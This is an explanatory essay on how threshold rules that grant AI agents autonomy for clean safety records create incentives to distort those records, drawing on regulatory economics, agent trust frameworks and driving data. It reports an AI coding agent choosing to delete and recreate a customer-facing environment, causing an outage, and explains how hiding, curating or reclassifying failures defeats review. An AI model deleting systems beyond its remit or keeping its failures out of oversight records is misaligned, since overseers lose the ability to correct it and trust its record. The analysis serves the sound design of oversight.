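# Incentives to distort an AI system's safety record when a good record earns it more autonomy

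## How a good safety record leads to less oversight

Organizations often decide how closely to supervise an AI system by looking at its past results. A system with few recorded mistakes is allowed to do more without a person checking, which saves staff time and speeds up the work. This gives everyone who contributes to the record a reason to want few mistakes in it, and those contributors often benefit when the checking stops.

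Suppose a company maintains its servers with an AI agent, an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running commands, changing files and sending messages. Before each job, the agent writes a plan, which an engineer reads and approves or rejects. These reviews take up much of the engineers' day. Management announces that the reviews will end once the agent has completed 500 jobs with no more than five failures.

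*Autonomy* is how far a system may act without a person approving or checking each action, and this agent has little of it for now. Management decides how closely to supervise the agent based on its *track record*, the logged history of its jobs and failures. The 500 jobs are the *exposure*, the amount of work that failures are divided by to get a rate, so management will accept a failure rate of up to 1 percent. Management has promised to follow a *threshold rule*, under which it grants autonomy once reported failures stay at or below a set number over a set amount of work.

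Autonomy is separate from ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that an agent with excellent test scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. When the company stops reviewing the agent's work, the agent's ability stays the same, but engineers no longer see its mistakes before they take effect.

A lot hangs on the word "reported". Say the agent really failed 12 times in its 500 jobs. With all 12 in the log, review continues. If seven of them go missing, for whatever reason, review ends and the agent carries on failing in 2.4 percent of its jobs with nobody reading its plans. (Honest counts have limits too: five failures in 500 jobs are compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent.)

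How much a system is used matters as much to its safety record as how many failures it has. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US conversations in which users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimates are rough, but on these figures the harm grew while the rate per conversation fell by more than two fifths. Anyone who can influence the number or type of jobs in the denominator can therefore change a failure rate without changing the number of failures.

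### Rules that exchange past results for freedom

Some published guidance resembles the invented company's scheme. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) defines four levels for software agents, named after job titles. A "Junior" agent recommends actions, and a person approves each one. After at least four weeks at that level, with people accepting more than 95 percent of its recommendations, it can become a "Senior" agent, which acts first and notifies people afterwards. After eight more weeks without a critical incident, it is eligible for "Principal", the level at which it works on its own within an approved domain. Promotion also requires security checks and signatures from named owners, and a Principal agent is demoted after any significant incident.

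The framework describes a healthcare IT team that adopted the scheme after a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The team's agent spent two weeks only reading and summarizing data, then four weeks proposing fixes, and staff approved more than 95 percent of the proposals unchanged. The Alliance added the same levels to its wider guidance that June, in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

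Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a formula. They divide an agent's outputs on one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs, and for each window W they compute a correction rate:

ρ(W) = (outputs in W that required a human correction) / N

The agent moves up a tier if ρ in the current window is at or below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person signs off. If the organization has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set proportion of outputs must also meet that scorer's threshold. The system withdraws autonomy without human sign-off when corrections climb too high. Because promotion requires ρ to have fallen, a team that corrects heavily at first and lightly later will meet that condition more easily than a team whose agent was good from the start, and an agent that had no corrections three windows ago cannot meet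 it at all.

Similar schemes have appeared for programming and scientific work. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each higher level requires stronger evidence, and agents are demoted automatically when their measurements worsen. In an example in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team revises its agent's settings after three months of routine software updates without incident, but keeps step-by-step review for changes to the login code, where two changes had raised serious questions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, still requires a person to approve every submission. Its developers want evidence that the agent can reliably carry out a class of actions without human correction before they drop the approval requirement for that class.

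Most of these are designs. The best evidence of what people actually do comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of people using its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent, though no written threshold was involved. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the shift may reflect the product's settings at the time, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed that. The figures also don't show whether the users who loosened control were the ones who had seen fewer failures.

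Anthropic then changed the default. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans since August 14, 2026 start in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. Anthropic based the decision on security tests, a controlled study and an analysis of real sessions. Outside firms carried out some of this work, but Anthropic, whose product gained autonomy, ran or commissioned all of it.

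In California, mileage thresholds for driverless vehicles are legally binding. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on April 28, 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Covington calculates a total of at least 100,000 miles for light vehicles and 1,000,000 for heavy ones before driverless commercial service. The rule text, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, lets truck makers drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 safety-driver miles in other jurisdictions. Cannon (2026) explains in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that conditions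 there must be comparable to California's.

California sets a fixed threshold for miles but not for failures. The manufacturer submits its own figures on system failures, collisions and hard-braking events over the past year, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The department then judges whether the application is sufficient, and Covington stresses how much discretion that leaves it. Officials may ask for more information or consult outside experts, but the initial counts come from the manufacturer. This kind of bargain is older than AI. Regulators have long offered workplaces and hospitals a *performance-based exemption*, which is relief from inspection or approval because past results were good.

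### From a failure to an entry in the record

A failure appears in a record only if someone enters it, and it can get lost at several points before then. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that can keep a harm out of a public incident database, and the list applies to a company's internal log with little change. In the table below, the developer is the firm that built the system, the deploying organization is the one that uses it, and the operator is the person running or supervising it at the time. The last column shows how control is usually divided among them.

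| Step | What has to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone, or some monitoring software, notices the failure | Operator; deploying organization, through its choice of what to monitor |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes the AI system as a cause | Deploying organization, often with the developer's technical help |
| Recording | Someone writes the event down and the entry survives | Operator and deploying organization; developer, if its software keeps the log |
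| Disclosure | The entry reaches someone who will report it | Deploying organization; for California's test vehicles, the manufacturer |
| Capture | The keeper of the official record takes up the report | Regulator or database editors; management, for an internal log |
| Fit with the definition | The event meets the record's definition of a failure | Regulator or management, who write the definition; whoever applies it to the event |

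An outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publicly illustrated most of these steps. In mid-December 2025, one of its customer-facing systems went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, which relays a Financial Times report.

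The 13-hour outage was easy to detect but harder to attribute. Amazon called it "user error, not AI error", as TechRadar reports in *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In a statement reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), the company blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The outage can be both user error and AI error, because the agent, Kiro, chose to delete the environment and badly set permissions let it. But under a rule that counts the agent's failures, Kiro has one failure on its record if the outage is classed as AI error and none if it is classed as user error.

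Amazon recorded the outage in an internal review, which TechRadar notes it never published. The public learned of the outage because four people spoke to the newspaper. Without them, a database built mainly from news articles could not have included it. The outage also may not meet the definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database, one of the two large public collections, covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, whereas Amazon says the outage had no big impact and prompted no customer inquiries. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, a claim the company calls entirely false. Amazon built the agent, deployed it and investigated the outage, so one company controlled every step up to disclosure.

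Less obvious failures can be missing from the record because nobody detects them. In the controlled study behind its change of default, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one routine permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users do, but real users approve 97 percent of permission requests.

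That 97 percent would exceed the Cloud Security Alliance's 95 percent threshold. The comparison is loose, because a permission request is a smaller decision than a recommendation, but it shows how a high acceptance rate can come from inattention. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, and an agent with that record would fall well below the threshold. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate in their own formula can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They define the rate by the outputs that required correction, but a log can include only the corrections somebody made.

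Losses compound from step to step. If each of the six steps lets through 85 percent of the failures that reach it, about 38 percent reach the record. Only four or five of the server agent's 12 failures are then recorded, and the agent passes without anyone having lied.

### Curating, manufacturing and honest error

In these cases, the record is too clean because of honest error, since the engineer missed a fault or the investigator wrongly blamed the permissions. People can also make a record too clean on purpose. *Curating* means selecting which true entries go into the record. For example, the engineers might send the agent password resets and keep the database migrations for themselves, while every line in the log remains accurate. *Manufacturing* means adding false entries or concealing failures, as when an engineer marks a botched job as complete or deletes its log. Both are forms of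 *gaming*, which means improving the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure.

An auditor can catch a false log entry by comparing it with what happened on the servers. A curated log will pass that audit line by line, because the distortion comes from the jobs that were never given to the agent. To detect it, the auditor needs to know what other work there was. California's rules guard against this kind of selection by requiring test miles "throughout the operational design domain", the full range of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, so 50,000 miles around one quiet suburb would not qualify a car for a whole city. However, the word "throughout" does not specify how many of the miles must be on difficult streets.

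Honest mistakes also tend to lower the count of recorded failures, so a gap between real and recorded failures is weak evidence that anyone distorted the record on purpose. The threshold rule grants more autonomy whenever the recorded count is low enough, whatever the reason, so a company that benefits from its engineers' inattention has little reason to correct it.

People can distort a safety record in four main ways. They can give the system easy work, which makes its record look better by changing the *task mix*, the shares of easy and hard tasks in the work that counts. They can leave failures out, and any failure that meets the reporting definition but is missing from the record is a case of *underreporting*. They can record an event under a category that does not count as a failure, which is *reclassification*. Or a supervisor can fix the system's errors before anyone logs them. The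 system then appears to make few errors when the supervisor in fact has a high *catch rate*, the share of errors a supervisor corrects before they cause harm.

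## When distorting the record pays

Whether anyone distorts a record in these ways depends largely on how much they would gain from a cleaner record and how much they would lose if caught. The invented example below puts numbers on both to illustrate the incentive. It does not estimate how any real company behaves.

Suppose the company with the server agent adopts a stricter threshold rule, under which reviews end if the team that runs the agent reports at most two failures in 1,000 tasks. The agent fails on 0.5 percent of its tasks, so the team can expect about five failures, give or take some luck. If failures are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events, and the chance of passing is

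P(pass) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

where m is the average number of failures that reach the log. The three terms in brackets stand for logs with zero, one and two failures. If the team reports everything, m is 5 and the agent passes about 12 percent of the time. That is roughly what the company wants, since this agent is two and a half times as unreliable as the rule allows.

Let V be the value of autonomy to the team, mostly from the hours it saves on reviews. Each failure the team hides is discovered with probability q, and each discovery causes the team a loss F, which might be a fine, a lost contract or a damaged career. The average loss from hiding one failure is therefore qF.

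| Share of failures hidden | Average number reported | Chance of passing | Average number hidden | Hiding pays if qF is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12% | 0 | – |
| Half | 2.5 | 54% | 2.5 | 0.17V |
| Four fifths | 1 | 92% | 4 | 0.20V |

Hiding half the failures raises the chance of passing by 42 percentage points, which is worth 0.42V, and carries an expected penalty of 2.5qF. It therefore pays when qF is below about 0.17V. If autonomy is worth $200,000 and one hidden failure in ten is discovered, the penalty would have to exceed about $335,000 per discovered failure to make hiding half the failures unprofitable.

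A team that finds it worthwhile to hide half its failures will do better by hiding more. Going from half to four fifths means hiding another 1.5 failures on average and adds 0.38V, so it is worthwhile when qF is below 0.25V. In this model, a team either hides nothing or hides nearly four fifths, and it switches to hiding when qF drops below about 0.2V. If the worst penalty for a hidden failure equals the reward, at least a fifth of hidden failures must be discovered for honesty to be the better choice.

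Hiding failures also makes the promotion rule less useful to the company. Suppose half the agents up for promotion are reliable and fail on 0.1 percent of tasks, while the other half are unreliable and fail on 0.5 percent. The teams with reliable agents report every failure. If the other teams do too, about 12 percent of the agents that pass are unreliable. That share rises to 37 percent if those teams hide half their failures. If they hide four fifths, it reaches 50 percent, the same as among all the candidates, so the company learns nothing from a pass about which kind of agent it has.

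"Hiding" here covers any method that keeps a failure out of the count, and the methods differ mainly in q and F. Deleting a log entry risks a large F, because nobody can mistake it for an accident. Calling a failure a user error risks a much smaller F, since the team can defend it as a judgment call. When the team keeps failures out of the log by giving the agent easier tasks, q is close to zero.

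### The failure that tips the count

The table assumes that the team settles on a share to hide before it starts. An engineer deciding about one particular failure faces a sharper calculation. Leaving that failure out changes the outcome only if the other failures in the log come to exactly two. With fewer than two others the agent passes anyway, and with more than two it fails anyway. So

value of hiding one failure = V × P(the other logged failures total exactly two)

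Suppose the log holds two failures and a third happens at task 900. If the engineer leaves it out, the agent passes as long as nothing else goes wrong in the last 100 tasks. The probability of that is about 61 percent, so hiding the failure is worth about 0.61V. If the third failure had happened at task 500, hiding it would be worth only about 0.08V, because the agent would probably fail again before the end. Hiding a first failure at task 900 is also worth about 0.08V.

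At the end of the 1,000 tasks, the team knows exactly how many failures occurred. If there were three, removing one earns the whole of V, but if there were ten, the team would have to remove eight to earn anything. A team that waits until then will therefore hide failures under penalties that would deter it from deciding in advance to hide a fixed share. At qF = 0.3V, for example, the team gains by reducing three, four or five failures to two, but not six. The agent then passes 62 percent of the time, and 58 percent of all logs show exactly two failures, compared with 8 percent under honest reporting.

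Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) gives the general condition for honest reporting. In its model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, knowing that an authority examines each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds guilty. Someone who confesses pays r instead and avoids examination. The model assumes that examinations are accurate and that people care only about expected costs, so a guilty person confesses if r is no more than p × s. With a sanction of $100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of examination, a guilty person will confess if confessing costs $10,000 or less.

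The authority does best by setting r equal to p × s. The same people commit the act as before, because the expected penalty has not changed, but the authority no longer spends money examining those who confess. The result still holds when examinations are imperfect, but r must be lower. If examiners miss half of the guilty people they examine, r can be at most half as large.

Under a threshold rule, r is the autonomy that a team gives up by reporting a failure. This loss is small for most failures and close to V for the one that pushes the count over the limit. To keep the team honest about every failure, qF would have to be at least V, about five times the level that deters a team that chooses in advance what share of failures to report. Some schemes waive fines for those who report, but r would still be above zero here because a reported failure counts against the limit.

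When a company ends reviews for teams with few reported failures, it also stops examining teams that stay silent about their failures and keeps examining those that report them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority does the opposite, concentrating on people who stay silent and no longer examining those who confess.

Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people don't always confess, even under rules meant to encourage it. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the penalty or don't realize they have broken a rule, and others know that their own chance of being caught is unusually low. The last explanation fits whoever maintains the logging software, who knows best which failures leave no trace.

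In some models, treating violators more leniently improves their conduct. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) studies polluters who must report on themselves to a regulator that can enforce the standard. It finds that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for noncompliance increase compliance. Violations are cheaper to admit when fines are lower, and the regulator can act on the violations it knows about.

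### When the grant ends the checking

The reward changes q, which we have treated as fixed so far. A hidden failure can surface while the agent is still under review, when an engineer reading a new plan notices that an earlier job never finished. It can also surface later, but that is much less likely once nobody reads the plans.

Suppose a hidden failure has a 20 percent chance of surfacing during the 1,000 tasks. If it doesn't, it has a 30 percent chance of surfacing afterwards, provided somebody keeps examining the agent's work. Then q is 44 percent. If the examinations end and the later chance drops to 5 percent, q is 24 percent. If F is half of V, qF is 0.22V with continued examination, just above the point where hiding failures stops being worthwhile. If the examinations end when the agent passes, a team that hides four fifths of its failures will pass 92 percent of the time and so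 will usually face the lower q. Its average qF is about 0.13V, well below that point, so the team gains by hiding failures.

The agent and the penalty are the same in both cases. A longer or more complete exemption raises the value of the reward, V, and also tends to lower q, the probability that the misconduct is discovered.

### Why regulators reward good records anyway

The team could also pass by improving the agent. Cutting the true failure rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent raises the chance of passing from 12 to 54 percent and earns 0.42V, the same as hiding half the failures. The model doesn't imply that teams will prefer to hide failures. If V is $200,000, the rule gives the team a reason to spend up to $84,000 on halving the failure rate, money it might not otherwise spend.

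Regulators have used rewards of this kind for decades, and economists have a good explanation of why. It began with a puzzle. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the pollution violations it saw, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) explained this with a model in which the regulator divides firms into two groups by their records.

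Firms in one group face few inspections and small fines or none, while firms in the target group face more of both. An inspector who catches a firm violating in the first group moves it to the target group, which it can leave only after an inspection finds it complying. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe the two groups as cooperative and non-cooperative. Because heavy enforcement is burdensome, firms will go to some trouble to be in the cooperative group.

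Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, restates the model in a form that shows how much this adds. Suppose there is no fine in the lightly inspected group, the fine in the target group is K, and a passed inspection always earns release. A firm in the target group then complies if its cost of complying for one period is no more than

Q = p₂K + β × p₂ × p₂K / (1 − β(1 − p₁))

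where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of inspection in the light and target groups, and β is the weight the firm gives to next period's costs compared with this period's. The first term is the ordinary expected fine. The second is the value of getting out.

For illustration, suppose K is $100,000, p₁ is 5 percent, p₂ is 20 percent and β is 0.95. The expected fine is $20,000 and the prospect of release adds about $39,000, so a firm will spend up to about $59,000 to comply. The regulator has nearly tripled the amount a firm will spend without raising the fine or inspecting the target group more often.

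The improvement is partial, however. A firm for which compliance costs $50,000 a period complies in the target group until it earns its release, then violates until an inspector catches it. With these figures, it is in the target group, and so complies, about a fifth of the time. That is still better than inspecting every firm equally. The two-group scheme inspects this firm in 8 percent of periods on average, and at a flat 8 percent the expected fine would be $8,000 and the firm would never comply.

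Firms with very low compliance costs comply in both groups, provided the light group has some expected fine, and firms with very high costs comply in neither, so targeting can influence only the firms in between. Friesen points out that targeting offers no advantage to a regulator that wants full compliance, because moving to the target group is no threat to a firm that never violates. Such a regulator must make the expected fine in the light group exceed the cost of compliance, just as it would with a single group. For a company that frees an AI agent from review, the model therefore predicts that the team will make a real effort while it is trying to get out of review and less effort afterwards.

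Raymond (1999), in a paper also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result depends heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the two-group scheme in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. They found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and they explain the difference with a simple model of limited rationality. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers another explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others.

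*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) reviews evidence that US regulators do target enforcement based on past compliance in practice. The evidence includes a study of Clean Water Act enforcement at pulp and paper mills, and the study's results generally fit the model.

The larger difficulty for AI systems is the source of the record. In Harrington's model, a firm leaves the target group because an inspector visited and found it complying, and it cannot leave by reporting its own compliance. Friesen notes that the results still hold with imperfect inspections, as long as they can distinguish compliers from violators to some extent. A threshold rule that relies on the team's own log offers the same kind of reward without an inspection, so Harrington's result supports such a rule only to the extent that somebody else checks the log.

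Friesen's own proposal reduces the role of the record further. It moves firms into the target group at random and releases them only after they pass an inspection. The scheme isn't feasible when compliance targets or compliance costs are high, but where it is feasible, it needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to put some back under review at random, even if their logs are clean.

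### Work that the count leaves out

Even a team that would never falsify a log has to divide its time between fixing the faults counted in its safety record and looking for unnoticed failures, writing up near misses and improving the monitoring. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes choices like this between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't.

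In their model a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measurements of some of them and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to what it measures. The worker dislikes risk, finds extra effort increasingly costly and will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and a second not at all. As long as the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate on the measured task is

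B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the worker puts more into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it.

If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. With B₁ at 10, B₂ at 8 and a ratio of 0.5, the best bonus falls from 10 to 6. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a ratio of −0.5 raises the best bonus to 14. When the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is essential, the best bonus can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-remodeling contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is hard to measure. If a job done without care is worthless to the homeowner,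 a fixed fee is better than any bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The threshold rule penalizes finding and logging failures, whereas the contractor's courtesy merely goes unrewarded. Courtesy takes time away from finishing the kitchen, but it doesn't make the kitchen look later than it is. A team that searches harder for failures finds more of them, and each one it logs brings it closer to losing the reward.

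Some work both exposes an AI system's faults and helps fix them. Automatic tests, for example, catch an agent's mistakes and show engineers what to repair, so a team that expects to fix faults quickly has reason to build them. How much good it does to reward a good record with more autonomy depends on how much of the available work does both.

In a footnote on outright manipulation, Holmstrom and Milgrom say that if a worker can inflate the measurement and doing so wastes resources, the employer should weaken the bonus until the waste it causes balances the real work it encourages. They also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave geography students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Ordinary teaching would also have raised the scores, but giving out answers was less work.

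### Hiding and improving as rivals

The balance between gaming and real improvement therefore depends heavily on which takes fewer resources. *Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) models this choice. A firm sells a product whose quality is high or low. Customers can't see the quality, so they pay according to how likely they think it is to be high. The firm can invest up to c per unit of time, which makes high quality more likely the next time quality changes. While quality is low, bad news arrives at random. The firm can pay up to k per unit of time to hide this news from customers, who know it can do so but never learn whether it has.

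The outcome depends on whether k is above or below

c × (1 + r/λ)

where λ is how often quality has a chance to change and r is how heavily the firm discounts the future. In one of Hauser's worked examples c is 0.3, λ is 1 and r is 0.1, which puts the cutoff at 0.33.

Below the cutoff the firm never invests. It can always pay k to hide bad news, so low quality never costs it more than k at any moment, and avoiding so small a loss doesn't justify the investment. Customers work this out, so the firm's reputation eventually falls to zero, and so do its profits. Hiding research was far cheaper than changing the product in two of Hauser's examples: the Sugar Research Foundation paid three scientists $50,000 to downplay research linking sugar to heart disease, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about cigarettes.

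When k is moderately above the cutoff, the model has equilibria in which quality stays high in the long run. The firm hides bad news early on to protect its reputation while its investment takes effect, and it keeps investing so that it won't have to keep paying to hide bad news. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because a firm that customers expect not to invest may have no reason to start.

In the server company's case, qF corresponds to k. Suppose that autonomy is worth $200,000, one in ten hidden failures is discovered, and each discovery costs the team $100,000. Hiding half of the failures costs the team $25,000 on average. If halving the true failure rate costs $60,000, the team will hide failures, even though the improvement would be worth $84,000 to it. If the discovery rate rises to one in two, hiding half of the failures costs $125,000, which is more than it earns, so the team improves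 the agent instead. This comparison leaves out the cost of outages and repairs, which gives a team that bears it a further reason to improve the agent.

The analogy is imperfect because Hauser's customers draw conclusions from what they see, while a threshold rule only counts failures. In *Bad News Turned Good* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2022), a seller can censor reviews, and some buyers don't realize it. If there aren't too many of these naive buyers, the others treat any bad review that appears as a sign of quality, which gives the seller a reason to publish some. A manager could likewise see a few openly reported failures in a log as a good sign, but a fixed limit of two failures leaves no room for that judgment.

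Stafford adds voluntary disclosure to Harrington's two groups and separates accidental violations from deliberate ones. If the regulator promises lighter future enforcement in return for disclosure, firms look harder for accidental violations, repair more of the damage and report more often. Deliberate compliance may also rise, but under reasonable conditions it falls, because firms can earn lenient treatment by disclosing instead. With AI agents, a team could report minor faults freely to earn trust while hiding serious ones.

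Hauser concludes that making it more expensive to hide bad news can be worthwhile even if firms at first seem to hide as much as before, because investing becomes the better choice once the cost of hiding is high enough. This applies to logs as well as reviews. Hauser also warns against making hiding effectively impossible, because a new firm hit by bad news early on may permanently lose its reputation and any reason to improve. A threshold rule creates the same danger if it counts failures permanently. A team whose agent fails three times in its first 50 tasks can no longer pass, however good the agent becomes.

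## Choosing which tasks and trials are counted

Giving an agent easier work can change its failure rate enormously. Suppose the server agent fails on 5 percent of hard tasks, such as database migrations, and on 0.1 percent of easy ones, such as password resets. If h is the share of hard tasks in its work, then

failure rate = h × 5% + (1 − h) × 0.1%

With an even mix of hard and easy tasks, the rate is 2.55 percent. If 95 percent of the tasks are easy, the same agent's rate is 0.345 percent, about one-seventh as high.

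The company's original rule allowed five failures in 500 jobs. By the Poisson formula, this agent has about a 1 percent chance of passing with the even mix and about a 99 percent chance with the easy mix. If it passes on the easy mix and then gets the even mix, it will fail about 13 times in every 500 jobs. The mix can also reverse a comparison between two agents. If a rival fails a fifth less often on both kinds of task but gets the even mix, its failure rate is 2.04 percent, and it looks six times worse than this agent does on the easy mix.

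Whoever assigns the work controls h. At the server company this might be a dispatcher who sorts incoming requests. The dispatcher may send an awkward migration to the best human engineer because that is sensible, with no wish to distort the record. An engineer can also keep a hard job instead of passing it to the agent, or the developer can set the agent to decline tasks it is likely to get wrong. If the agent receives 250 hard and 250 easy tasks and declines 90 percent of the hard ones, it fails on about 0.55 percent of the tasks it attempts. Companies often want an agent to decline such tasks. But if the log omits them, a manager can't tell from it that the agent attempted only 25 of the 250 hard tasks.

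### Surgeons, trainees and pupils

The most thorough evidence on this kind of selection comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 through 1994.

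The study compares bypass patients with heart attack patients. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance and can turn a patient down, but a heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. If the report cards led surgeons to pick healthier patients, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients should not have.

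Dranove and colleagues found that after report cards were introduced, the severity of illness among bypass patients fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent relative to other states, with no such fall among heart attack patients. They measured severity by patients' hospital spending and hospital days in the year before treatment. They also cite a survey in which 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said that, because of the report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

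Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the patients being healthier, whereas earlier researchers had interpreted similar falls in New York as better care. Among all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, deaths did not fall and may have risen slightly. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital the year before, did clearly worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. A report card that covers only operations does not measure harm to patients who did not have surgery.

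The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards and assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the national trend. The main findings held up when the comparison group was only three neighboring states. Some of the sorting may also have helped patients, because teaching hospitals took on a larger share of the severely ill. Selection also seems to depend on the stakes. Healthcare Economist's *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from this and later work that report cards affect which patients surgeons choose only when the report cards are public.

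The evidence from job training is more mixed. From the 1980s, the US government judged local agencies under the Job Training Partnership Act partly by how many of their trainees found work, which gave staff a reason to enroll people who would have found work anyway. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act*, concluded that the program's placement rate in Tennessee would have been lower if it had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible. But Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, found that staff at a Texas training center favored applicants with the worst job prospects, despite the incentive. The caseworkers apparently cared more about helping the worst off than about their placement figures. An engineer curious about what an agent can do might likewise send it the hard jobs.

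Schools can change which pupils' scores count without turning anyone away. Florida graded its schools on test results but excluded some pupils with disabilities from the calculation. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed individual pupils and found that schools became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled after the testing began. Many of those pupils' scores then no longer affected their school's grade.

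### Highway miles and city miles

For automated driving, the type of road is the most important part of the task mix. Cars crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, and drivers have mostly used driver-assistance systems on freeways.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's safety reports from 2018 to early 2021. On average, Teslas crashed 43 percent less often per mile with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, than when people drove them with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But about 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30 percent of the other miles, and a national driving study found about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

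Goodall recalculated the crash rates for Autopilot and manual driving as if 28 percent of the miles in each had been on freeways, the share in the national study. For the first quarter of 2021, this raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles and the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.5. Over the whole period, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43 to 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is rough because the freeway shares come from a study of 25 Teslas, many of them driven around Boston.

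Tesla now publishes much more detail. Its *Article 39* collects safety evidence to support the company's request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets while a person watches. Tesla wants exemptions from European rules so that, for example, the system can start maneuvers itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The company is therefore using FSD's safety record to seek more autonomy for it. The table below uses Tesla's North American figures for January to October 2025. Major collisions are those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and manual driving means people driving Teslas with active safety features.

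| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busier town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

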